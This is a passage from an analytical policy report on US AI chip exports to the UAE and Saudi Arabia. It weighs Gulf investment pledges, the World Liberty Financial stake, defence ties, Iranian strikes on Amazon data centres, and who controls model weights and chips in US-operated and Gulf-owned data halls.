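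The official total has also barely moved. In February 2026, the UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* put Emirati investments above $1 trillion. *UAE highlights $1tn in US investments during Abu Dhabi Investment Forum* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that officials were still citing $1 trillion at a forum in New York in November. If hundreds of billions of dollars in new investment had arrived, the total should have risen noticeably. The $1 trillion figure is probably best read as a slogan about a large and real relationship rather than as a precise measure of money invested.

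### Saudi Arabia's pledge and its budget

Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in May 2025. According to The Hill's *Trump, Saudis secure $600B investment deal*, that included $142 billion of American weapons and other defence equipment, which again is a purchase rather than an investment. In November the crown prince raised the pledge to almost $1 trillion. Saudi direct investment in the United States was only $9.5 billion in 2023, according to the White House.

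It isn't clear how long Saudi Arabia has to fulfill its pledge. In January 2025, Trump asked for upwards of $1 trillion over four years, or about a fifth of the kingdom's output each year. Callen, in *The Saudi Trade and Investment Commitment to the United States in Perspective*, judged the pledge "extremely difficult to achieve" even over a longer period. The pledge equals nearly five years of the kingdom's oil exports and about two-thirds of its foreign assets. Since the government was running a deficit, Callen expected it would have to sell assets or borrow to pay for new commitments.

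The crown prince defended the $1tn pledge as part of a long-term business strategy, according to Fitzgerald (2025), in *Saudi Crown Prince says $1tn US investment pledge fits kingdom's business strategy*. But in Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia’s economic challenges raise doubts about commitments to U.S* (2026), Jonathan Ruhe of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America said that Saudi Arabia announced nearly half a trillion dollars of deals in Trump's first term and that "only a fraction of that ever came to fruition". Experts in the same article thought that a shortfall was highly unlikely to damage relations with Washington. If they are right, Saudi Arabia would face few consequences for breaking its promise to invest, even though that promise is much easier to observe than a promise to protect AI models.

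Saudi Arabia has not publicly cut its pledge, but its priorities have shifted toward domestic investment. In April 2026 the board of the Public Investment Fund, which owns Humain, approved a five-year strategy that Zawya describes as focused on building domestic industries. The fund ended 2025 with $910 billion in assets, according to Middle East Online's *Saudi PIF assets reach $910 billion in 2025, below Vision 2030 target* (2026), short of its $1.09 trillion target. The law firm Steptoe says the Iran war put new strains on government finances across the Gulf. Callen later reported a large Saudi deficit in the first quarter of 2026, though he expected higher oil revenue to limit the deficit over the year.

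In July 2026 the fund signed a memorandum with the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods. Arab News' *PIF signs $15bn financing deal with US EXIM to support strategic projects* (2026) reports that the bank would provide up to $15 billion of long-term credit to the fund's companies. That is good for American exporters, but it is roughly the reverse of a Saudi stake in America, because the American agency would bear the loss if the borrowers failed to pay.

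### Matching data centres, and the wait for chips

The UAE made one investment promise that concerns AI directly. According to the White House, the UAE committed in the May 2025 AI agreement to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". The promise addressed critics' fear that the Gulf would draw computing away from the United States. If the Abu Dhabi campus reaches its planned 5 gigawatts, the UAE would have to back at least 5 gigawatts of American data centres too.

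The promise is loosely worded. "Finance" could cover a loan or a minority stake in a project that someone else would have built anyway. The White House summary gives no deadline and no rule for dividing the credit when several investors share a project. The second omission matters because one of the main Emirati vehicles, a partnership between MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and others, seeks to raise up to $100 billion from all its backers together. G42 lists computing sites in California, Minnesota, Texas and New York but not their capacities, so readers can't compare them with the 500 megawatts that the UAE expected to switch on in Abu Dhabi by the end of 2026.

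Whether or not the UAE keeps its promise, an extra data centre in Texas doesn't make one in Abu Dhabi any better guarded. But it would leave the United States with more computing at home if the country ever lost access to the Gulf's.

During 2025 the Commerce Department treated investment almost as a payment for chip licences. Tom's Hardware, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reported in October that the UAE had promised to invest up to a billion dollars in return for approval to buy a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise its investments before he approved the licences. The delay reportedly frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and some people privately blamed Lutnick for it. The White House had described a different bargain, which matched investment in data centres rather than dollar amounts.

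BIS issued the first licences that month, nearly five months after the agreement. Bloomberg's sources said the approval followed concrete Emirati plans to invest a reciprocal amount, according to Arabian Business. But Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reported that the chips went to American customers such as Oracle for projects in the UAE. G42 did not receive its own authorisation until November 19. The investment plans therefore helped get chips into the country, but they were not immediately enough for Washington to authorise sales to G42.

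The two governments later discussed security as a separate condition. At the first meeting of their working group on the agreement, the United States called its commitments "ironclad" but made continued access to chips depend on "demonstrable security compliance", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. The UAE reaffirmed its $1.4 trillion investment pledge at the same meeting. Even so, G42 can buy chips without a licence only until around April 2027, and its executives have reportedly discussed selling a majority stake to Americans to keep that access.

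### Can American assets serve as collateral?

The best argument for treating the money as evidence that the investor can be trusted is that it works like collateral, which the investor would lose if Washington caught it passing chips to China. A smelter in Oklahoma can't be moved abroad, and the government can freeze shares held by a New York bank. American presidents have frozen other states' assets before, including Iran's in 1979 and Russia's in 2022.

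A lender and a borrower normally agree in advance on what counts as a default and what the lender may then take. The White House's summary of the AI agreement mentions Emirati commitments to prevent the diversion of American technology, but attaches no penalty to the investments if those commitments fail. Neither government has publicized such a penalty elsewhere. Without one, a president would have to decide after the fact to freeze an ally's assets, perhaps over a smuggling case in which the ally denied any knowledge. The United States froze Iranian assets after Iran took American diplomats hostage, and Russian assets after Russia invaded Ukraine, which is weak evidence that it would do the same over a few missing racks of chips. Stopping further chip deliveries is a much more believable threat, and Washington can make it whether or not the UAE has invested anything.

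Money that the UAE has promised but not yet spent gives it leverage over the United States, which stands to lose the investment. An American official who wanted to suspend G42's access would have to consider the factories and data centres that might not get built, and so would members of Congress from the states where they are planned.

Abu Dhabi's funds were large investors in America well before 2025, but those investments did not stop G42 from building its data centres with Huawei equipment. American intelligence also reportedly learned in 2022 of a transfer of technology to Huawei, which, if it happened, the investments did not prevent either. G42 changed course when American officials made specific demands and Microsoft offered it something in return. This suggests that conditions matter more than the size of the investor's portfolio.

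Emirati investment also gives the UAE influence in Washington. In its July 2026 notice, BIS cited growing trade ties and the supposed $1 trillion in investment among its reasons for letting Emirati buyers skip individual licences. The investment is supposed to give Washington leverage over the UAE, but here it helped justify checking the UAE less. The UAE had also wanted faster reviews from the federal committee that screens foreign investments for security risks, and in May 2025, days before Trump's visit, the Treasury announced a fast-track programme.

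The collateral could be hard to use, as GlobalFoundries shows. Al Otaiba cites the company, which makes classified military chips, as proof of Emirati reliability. *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the American government was preparing to take a further 4 percent of it. Washington could hardly punish the Emirati shareholder by disrupting a supplier that the American government partly owns and depends on.

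Investment in the United States is weakest as evidence that a state will keep model weights safe, because a state that sincerely wants to protect them may still lack the skill. Using the investments as collateral could also do harm after a theft. If the UAE might lose its American assets by admitting the theft, it would have a reason to keep quiet, even though the model's owner would need to know within hours.

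Investments in AI labs are a partial exception. According to Al Mubarak's press release, Emirati entities are investing in leading labs. A shareholder in a lab loses money if a rival obtains its models for free, so the investor has a direct reason to care about the security of that lab's model weights. The investment would be stronger evidence if the investor also paid for better security in the data halls that hold those weights.

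### World Liberty Financial

The most serious dispute over Emirati money concerns a much smaller sum, which went to a company belonging to the president's family. Trump and his sons launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in September 2024 with Steve Witkoff, later Trump's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Aryam, an investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, agreed to buy 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later.

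House Oversight Democrats (2026) drew on that reporting to trace the first $250 million. About $187 million went to Trump family entities, including one in which the president personally holds a 70 percent stake, and $31 million went to entities affiliated with Witkoff. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel took two of the five seats on World Liberty's board, alongside Eric Trump and Zach Witkoff.

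In a second transaction, in May 2025, MGX, which Tahnoon also chairs, invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, and paid with USD1, a stablecoin issued by World Liberty. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. The issuer usually holds a dollar of safe assets for every token and keeps the interest, so it earns money for as long as someone holds the tokens. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 percent return on the $2 billion would bring in $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million. The deal also raised the value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion.

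The senators' staff report, published in June 2026, lists ten developments since the investment that benefited the UAE and concludes that they "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Several are American decisions that clearly benefited the Emiratis, such as the approval of G42's investment in the American chip company Cerebras, a $1.4 billion arms sale and the November 2025 chip authorisation. Two others helped Binance, as regulators dropped a lawsuit against the company and Trump pardoned its founder, Changpeng Zhao. But the list also includes the end of the Biden administration's chip rule, which would have affected most of the world, and G42's announcement about its monitoring system, which was not an American decision.

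The evidence linking the payments to the chips is mainly the order in which they happened and the overlap of people involved. No publicly known message or witness ties one to the other. In February 2026, the House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to find out whether the stake had influenced the licences and whether officials had consulted career staff. Their letter refers to Trump's approval of 500,000 chips in May 2025, but that was a preliminary agreement. The department first authorised sales to G42 six months later, allowing up to 35,000 chips.

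Two facts count against the suspicion. Humain received the same allowance on the same day, although Tahnoon's purchase had nothing to do with Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department also kept the UAE waiting for months while it pressed for more investment, which would be odd if the UAE had already paid for access. Other facts are more consistent with the suspicion. Aryam paid a large sum up front, the parties kept the deal secret, and the UAE later received an export exemption that Saudi Arabia did not. The Commerce Department attributes the exemption to the UAE's role as a major defence partner and its support for American security interests. After the exemption took effect, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Lutnick and the head of BIS to explain it to the Senate Banking Committee.

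When Democrats raised the stake at the February hearing, Jacob Helberg of the State Department rejected the implication. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE could not otherwise have obtained the technology, when the United States wants to export AI chips. That is a reasonable answer about policy in general, but it doesn't explain why G42 qualified. Al Mubarak's press release, from the same month as the Senate report, praises Emirati investment at length without mentioning World Liberty. TNW noted in September that no one had made a finding of improper conduct against any party.

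The stake weakens the collateral argument even if it secured no favors, because the threat to punish a breach works only if the president is willing to carry it out. If G42 were caught breaking the rules, Trump would have to decide whether to punish a company whose chairman is his family's business partner.

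## Does a security partnership make the Gulf a safe place for AI computing?

The UAE and Saudi Arabia both rely on the United States as their main military partner, and in 2026 the UAE helped it fight Iran. This is good evidence that the UAE sides with the United States, at least against Iran, but much weaker evidence that American chips and models are safe in the Gulf. The defence agreements barely cover data centres, and Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the region during the same war.

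A data centre is exposed to both theft and physical attack. Thieves may copy model weights, remove chips or use them without permission. A loyal host country can do a lot to prevent theft, but it can do much less to stop missiles, and its loyalty to the United States may be the reason the data centre is attacked.

### What the UAE has done as an ally

Ambassador Al Otaiba first cites the F-16 fighters and THAAD missile defences that the UAE has long operated. In its 2009 civil nuclear agreement with the United States, the UAE also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two ways to make material for a nuclear bomb.

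In September 2024 the Biden administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner, a status previously held only by India. The July 2026 export notice in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, mentions an accompanying agreement to help the two countries' forces work together and to expand defence trade. As described there, the agreement does not involve commercial data centres.

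When BIS eased its export rules for the UAE in July, it cited the country's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign in the war with Iran. The notice doesn't describe that role, but according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *U.S. Relaxes AI Chip Curbs for UAE Following Support in Iran Conflict*, American officials said that the Emirates took part in military strikes, intercepted Iranian missiles and drones, and helped keep commercial ships safe in the Strait of Hormuz.

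Any country would shoot down missiles aimed at its own cities, so the interceptions prove little about loyalty. Joining the strikes is stronger evidence, because Iran is a close neighbour that can hit back. The UAE also had trade to lose. In January, Trump had threatened 25 percent tariffs on countries that trade with Iran, which include the UAE, as Varghese points out in *Major move*.

But American officials worry mainly about chips and models reaching China, and a country can be a brave ally against Iran without being careful about its Chinese business partners. The war did not force the UAE to choose between Washington and Beijing, and Emirati officials have been open about wanting to keep their ties with China in areas other than AI.

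### What Saudi Arabia has signed

Trump and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman signed a Strategic Defense Agreement at the White House on November 18, 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia and US sign strategic defense agreement* (2025) describes its purpose as long-term defence cooperation and regional stability. According to the White House, the agreement makes it easier for American defence firms to operate in the kingdom, brings in Saudi money to offset American costs, and affirms that the kingdom sees the United States as its "primary strategic partner". Neither account mentions computing or a duty for either country to fight for the other.

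Trump also designated Saudi Arabia a Major Non-NATO Ally. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S* lists the benefits of that status, which include hosting American war stockpiles, borrowing defence materials for joint research, getting priority for surplus equipment, and being allowed to buy depleted uranium ammunition. Saudi firms may also bid for some Pentagon repair contracts abroad. These privileges are useful to a defence ministry, but they place no duties on Humain, the Saudi AI company.

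The kingdom's AI agreement is separate, and the public part of it is about building data centres rather than guarding them. Foreign Minister Prince Faisal bin Farhan and Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed it on November 19, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025). The governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) covers the supply of advanced chips, the building of AI infrastructure, training and investment. It refers to "shared security commitments" without naming any, and it contains nothing about model weights or who may use the chips.

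The kingdom has made its firmest military promises to countries other than the United States. It signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, two months before the American agreement, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes. In August 2026 it signed the Makkah Joint Defense Agreement with Pakistan and Türkiye. Under it, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all three, according to Arab News' *The Makkah Agreement* (2026).

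All of this is consistent with calling the United States the primary partner. But Pakistan buys most of its imported weapons from China, so an American official weighing the Saudi alliance would want to know how closely the Saudi and Pakistani militaries will work together, and whether any of that work has any connection to Humain.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is more relevant, because its members' plans include data centres. The UAE became its ninth signatory in January 2026. Al Otaiba (2026) said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the United Arab Emirates* that this reinforced a principle his country shares with the United States, that the future of AI "must be grounded in trust".

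NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints the whole declaration. The members "seek to build and deploy only trusted information networks", a term that includes data centres, free from the control of countries or "entities of concern". They also recognise the importance of coordinating enforcement of policies that protect sensitive technology from undue access. The declaration mentions the most advanced AI models once, in a list of areas where members might form partnerships, and does not mention model weights.

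Governments that sign the Pax Silica declaration state an aim but don't agree to do anything that another member could check. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls it a non-binding declaration of intent. Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* reports that journalists pressed Jacob Helberg of the State Department on what members would have to do. He mentioned information sharing but gave few other details, and he didn't directly answer a question about whether members would have to limit exports to China.

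Pax Silica membership has also become less exclusive. Startmag reported 24 members by June 2026, including Kazakhstan, Panama and Costa Rica, and *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) counted 25 by August. At the June summit the UAE signed a second text, a statement on AI opportunities. According to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, the statement includes commitments to light regulation and joint energy research, neither of which would protect a data centre. Bahrain signed it too, though it is not a member of Pax Silica.

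Saudi Arabia was not a member of Pax Silica in January. Helberg told reporters then that he had held a first round of talks with Riyadh, but he pointed out that the United States and Saudi Arabia already had a substantial AI deal. Varghese reports that Helberg wouldn't say whether an invitation would follow. The kingdom was still missing from Startmag's list of main signatories in June. Its absence is weak evidence about security, since members promise so little, but it suggests that Riyadh is less keen than Abu Dhabi to be seen in an American bloc, or that Washington is less keen to include it.

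### Guarding fighters and guarding models

A good record with weapons is a fair reason to expect a good record with chips, as long as someone keeps counting the chips. The UAE bought 80 F-16s, each with a serial number, and it would notice if one were missing. Chips can be counted too, although they are much smaller and arrive by the tens of thousands. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American goods.

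Weights are more like the secret information that comes with a weapon, such as its software, radar settings and technical manuals. The Emirati forces must have been protecting some of this information for decades, which counts in the country's favour, but it is hard to judge how well they have done it. A spy can copy a manual without taking it, so an absence of known losses is much weaker evidence of good security for information than for aircraft.

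Washington also withholds the most sensitive information from arms buyers. When it exports a fighter jet, it normally keeps the software's source code at home, even if the buyer is a close ally. An American company can't withhold the weights of a model it runs in Abu Dhabi, because the chips there need them to run it. The United States has little history of entrusting the UAE with the equivalent of source code, so the UAE's record with American weapons doesn't show whether it can be trusted with model weights, which is the most important question here.

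Soldiers guard the F-16s, but in a Gulf-owned data center the security of the model weights would depend on the staff of a company such as G42, which hires internationally. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the AI talent in the UAE was educated there, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. People educated abroad are no less honest than anyone else, but they are harder to vet because their records are spread over several countries, some of which may not help.

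The reported transfer of G42 technology to Huawei suggests that a country can protect American weapons while one of its companies fails to protect technology. If the transfer happened, technology was leaving an Emirati company while the Emirati air force was protecting its F-16s without any known loss. American officials have not treated the weapons record as sufficient, since a planned sale of F-35 fighters to the UAE fell through partly because of Huawei's role in the country.

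The alliance may have made the weights harder to protect. BIS cited the UAE's military help as a reason for relaxing its export rules, and Just Security argues that the American government can now see less of what happens in Emirati data centres and has less legal authority over it. If so, the UAE's conduct in a war against Iran has reduced the checks meant to deal with China.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

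The war disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, within days. On March 1, 2026, customers in the UAE and Bahrain began reporting outages. Amazon said at first that "objects" had hit a data centre in the UAE and caused "sparks and fire", and about 60 of its services went down in the region, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

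A day later Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the UAE. Fortune (2026) reported that a drone that landed nearby had damaged a third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water from the firefighting caused further damage. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) quoted Amazon as saying it expected a "prolonged" recovery.

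Cloud companies plan for fires and power cuts by dividing each region into "availability zones", which are separate data centres that can take over from one another. Amazon had three zones in the UAE. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of them at once, which defeated the standard backup plans. Engineers design zones on the assumption that accidents happen one at a time, but an enemy can target several zones at once.

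Drone activity disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again later in March. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters as saying that the strike in the UAE was the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre. On April 30, Amazon said that neither region could yet support customers' applications. It had stopped billing, and full recovery could take nearly six more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again, Just Security reported.

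On September 15, Amazon said it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in one of the three Emirati zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) describes the whole Bahrain region as effectively offline, and *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) calls the loss of data permanent. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon said it was replacing the damaged infrastructure and would give an update on restoring service "in the coming months".

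In a strike like this, an AI company would lose its chips, which are expensive and scarce, and the service they were providing. It would not lose the model, because it would have copies of the weights elsewhere. For export control, this is much less serious than a theft, since China could not use the destroyed chips. But it may well be worse than a theft for a bank or hospital that depends on the service.

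### Allies as targets

Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility for the drone strikes and said that it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to Haranas. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington, arguing that the United States made hosting data centres a "loyalty test" for the Gulf states and then also used the centres for military purposes. Iran was firing at Gulf countries that host American forces anyway, so it might have hit some data centres whatever they were used for. But the Guard's stated reason fits the article's argument and suggests that a data centre is in more danger if an American company runs it.

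In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE, the UAE's most important AI project and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, as a possible target. The video included a map of the site, whose location had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed the location to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked during the war.

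The partnership supplies the interceptors that have kept the damage down, but it also gives Iran a reason to attack. Saudi Arabia has the same problem. The damage to Amazon was in the UAE and Bahrain, but Riyadh is about 400 kilometres from Bahrain and well within range of Iranian missiles.

### What the UAE is doing about it

Al Otaiba gave the Emirati reply in his Washington speech on May 8. "We have learned how to build in a dangerous neighborhood," he said. He promised that the UAE would review its data centres, energy facilities and logistics hubs and "harden what needs hardening", but he gave no budget or schedule.

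By September the UAE was revising the design of its 5-gigawatt campus as a result of the review, six people told Reuters. It had meant to build the whole campus on a single site of 10 square miles. Under the new plan, it would finish the first phase there, with some added protection from air attack, and would probably spread the rest across the country. Some data centres might go underground, and officials were considering putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new design also included interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling.

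Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final, or what it would cost. G42 said work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that its details were under continuous review. Eric Leandri, chief executive of Aleria, a smaller Emirati company, was more direct. He said the company had thought of building one centre but now had to distribute it, "especially for security reasons", according to Essaid in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*.

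Spreading chips across many sites is sensible protection against missiles, but it makes theft harder to prevent. Each site needs its own guards, access controls and vetted technicians, and the network links between sites give intruders more places to try. Training one large model is also harder when the chips are far apart. An underground bunker with one entrance is difficult both to bomb and to rob, but building one is slow and expensive.

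Cost may determine how much of this the UAE does. Before the war, it took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States, according to a model described by Just Security. The model adds a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment. Under these fairly mild assumptions, which leave out the cost of building inside a mountain, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States.

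## If Americans run the halls, what do the hosts still control?

In a US-operated hall, the Gulf state still controls the land, the electricity and the police, while the American company controls the machines and the accounts that run them. If the company also keeps the encryption keys out of the host's reach, model weights in the hall are fairly safe even from the host government. The chips are less safe, because the government can seize the building. Both states also want halls of their own, where a Gulf company would control the accounts and probably the keys.

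### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE's biggest offer is the planned 5-gigawatt campus. According to the Commerce Department, American cloud companies could use it to serve the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

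The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. G42 builds it, OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate it, and Nvidia supplies the chips, according to Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub*. Cisco and Japan's SoftBank are also partners. The Straits Times puts the cost at $30 billion. G42 reportedly owns the project, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for a Georgetown University research centre.

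It is less clear who will own the chips inside. The Commerce Department gave its October 2025 licences to American customers such as Oracle, so Oracle probably owns at least some of the chips and rents computing to OpenAI. Chavez expected the first gigawatt to hold around 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. But a GB300 needs only about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 100,000 would fill the first 200 megawatts. A full gigawatt could hold about 500,000.

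Those first 200 megawatts are running a little late. In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. On December 8, 2026, Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that the two buildings for this phase were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that they were only then entering commissioning, when engineers test a new facility before it opens. A delay of a few months is modest for a site that Iran had threatened to attack, but it means that OpenAI and Oracle have no record yet of running the campus securely.

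The other four gigawatts are much less certain. In October 2025 G42's Talal Al Kaissi said the company was "in deep discussions with other hyperscalers from the U.S." about them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The UAE has since considered spreading that capacity across the country.

### Who gets the chips

Under the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year, 100,000 would go to systems that G42 operates and 400,000 to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, according to Chavez. The quota's duration is uncertain. At 2 kilowatts each, 500,000 chips need about a gigawatt, so filling the campus would take roughly five years of imports at the full rate.

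G42 would receive only a fifth of the chips, but that is 100,000 GB300s a year, and in 2025 that many would have rivalled the largest AI installations in the world. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 chips for G42, about a third of one year's share.

Washington could enforce such a split by licensing each purchase. But since July 2026, G42 has been able to buy advanced chips without a licence, so any cap on its share now has to be enforced another way.

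### Microsoft's halls

Microsoft has the longest record of running American AI chips in the UAE. It expects to spend $15.2 billion there between 2023 and 2029, including its $1.5 billion stake in G42 and more than $10 billion on data centres and equipment (Microsoft, 2025).

Microsoft measures its chips in A100s, an Nvidia model from 2020. Biden administration licences allowed it to build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, and licences approved in September 2025 allowed the equivalent of 60,400 more, in the form of GB300s. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100 at standard 16-bit arithmetic, so the second batch is probably only about 7,500 physical chips. The 35,000 GB300s authorised for G42 two months later equal about 280,000 A100s, more than three times Microsoft's total. Oracle and other American operators would add to the American side, but the first approvals still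 did not obviously favour American operators by four to one.

Microsoft says its first licences required "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions" and that the newer ones rest on "updated and stringent technology safeguards", but it does not list the conditions or safeguards. Chavez pieces together some of the related promises from public reporting on Microsoft's agreement with G42. G42 would check customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities. Microsoft also considered a "vault-within-a-vault", a locked and electronically isolated area for chips and model weights inside G42's larger data centre. A joint committee is meant to review compliance every quarter. If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London instead of relying on Emirati courts. This is useful in a commercial dispute, but a payment would not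 undo the theft of a model.

The agreement appears to cover only the systems that Microsoft operates inside G42's buildings. G42's other AI projects, including some that use Microsoft technology, seem to fall outside it. Stargate UAE had no equivalent agreement when Chavez wrote in October 2025. The project came under the broader partnership between the two governments, and the detailed security terms of that partnership were still unsettled.

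Microsoft uses its Emirati chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers as well as its own. So it is probably storing several companies' weights in the UAE, and a security failure in its halls could harm labs that have no data centre there. In 2024 ThePrint reported that Microsoft planned to provide G42 with model weights as well as chips. This would be much riskier than letting G42 use models on Microsoft's machines, because Microsoft could not take back a copy of the weights. It is unknown whether Microsoft gave G42 any weights.

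### Saudi Arabia's joint projects

Humain's projects with American companies are harder to sort into US-operated and Gulf-owned halls. Amazon and Humain both plan to "provide, deploy and manage" the chips at a planned site in Riyadh, which would include Amazon's own Trainium chips and Nvidia's, according to Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN Expand Partnership with NVIDIA AI Infrastructure* (2025). The announcement does not specify how the two companies would divide the work, but Chavez expected Amazon to operate the cloud software while Humain built and ran Saudi models. The building's ownership was not public.

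Humain will also resell Amazon's cloud services. This could complicate customer checks, because Amazon might know some customers only through Humain's paperwork.

The division of control is less clear in the xAI project. xAI's *Grok goes Global with KSA* (2025) says xAI and Humain will "design, build, and operate" data centres together. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Announces xAI, Humain, Nvidia Partnership To Launch 500MW Project* (2025) says the work will start with a 50-megawatt stage. Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN* reports that the first cluster will have about 18,000 GB300s and support the training of future Grok models. If so, the site could hold weights that xAI has not yet released, and the agreement to "operate" the data centres together does not make clear who would guard them.

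Nvidia had promised Humain 18,000 chips of the same model in May 2025. Saudi officials described those as a sovereign asset for training national models, according to Chavez. The two sets may well be the same 18,000 chips. If so, Humain has gone from planning a purely Saudi cluster to sharing it with an American lab. That could improve security if xAI controls the machines, but whether it does isn't clear from the announced terms.

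In another project, AMD and Cisco hold minority stakes in a joint venture with Humain, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Luma, an American AI company, has contracted for the venture's entire first 100 megawatts. Humain presumably holds the majority, so the hall appears to be Gulf-owned. AMD and Cisco have a financial interest in seeing the venture run properly, but minority shareholders don't necessarily control who can log in.

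Humain also plans to build a 250-megawatt data centre with Together AI, a San Francisco company that rents out computing and specialises in open models. The venture capital arm of the Saudi oil company Aramco led Together's last funding round, which raised $800 million, according to Middle East AI News (2026). An American partner is a weaker check on a Saudi company if the partner depends on Saudi money.

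Humain's "AI factories" with Nvidia give the kingdom the most control, because Humain would own and operate everything and Nvidia would only be a supplier. Humain is also expanding elsewhere. In September 2026, it and the data-centre developer DataVolt started building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

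### Foreign law on Saudi soil

The "data embassies" that Humain's Tareq Amin has advertised have no equivalent in the UAE's campus plan. The Saudi communications regulator set out rules for them in a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025), a law firm's guide to the draft, describes three kinds of "hub":

- A private hub would belong to a foreign government, for its sole use and under its own law. The two states would sign an agreement, and the staff would have immunities like those of diplomats.
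- An extended hub would have an outside operator, such as a cloud company, and would also follow the law of the foreign country.
- A virtual hub would have a Saudi-incorporated operator, but the law of the customers' home country would govern their data. That country's courts could issue binding orders about the data, and Saudi authorities would help to enforce them.

Before the chip deals of May 2025, analysts and industry insiders thought the law might help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips, according to Computer Weekly. An extended hub could reassure an American company that a Saudi court wouldn't order it to open its systems.

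But the draft makes a large exception by letting the Saudi Council of Ministers end an agreement or approval to protect national security, or if diplomatic relations broke down. A guest country would then have 120 days to retrieve its data, according to EnterpriseAM. That is plenty of time to protect model weights, since an operator can quickly delete its local copies and keep others at home. Moving thousands of racks of chips out of the country would take longer and require the cooperation of the government that had just ended the agreement.

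CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the proposal as a draft that the kingdom has not enacted.

### Who controls each layer

Control of a data centre has at least ten layers, and the host keeps several even when an American company runs the hall.

| Layer | US-operated hall | Gulf-owned hall |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Host, through G42, in Abu Dhabi. Unknown for Amazon's site in Riyadh. | G42 or Humain |
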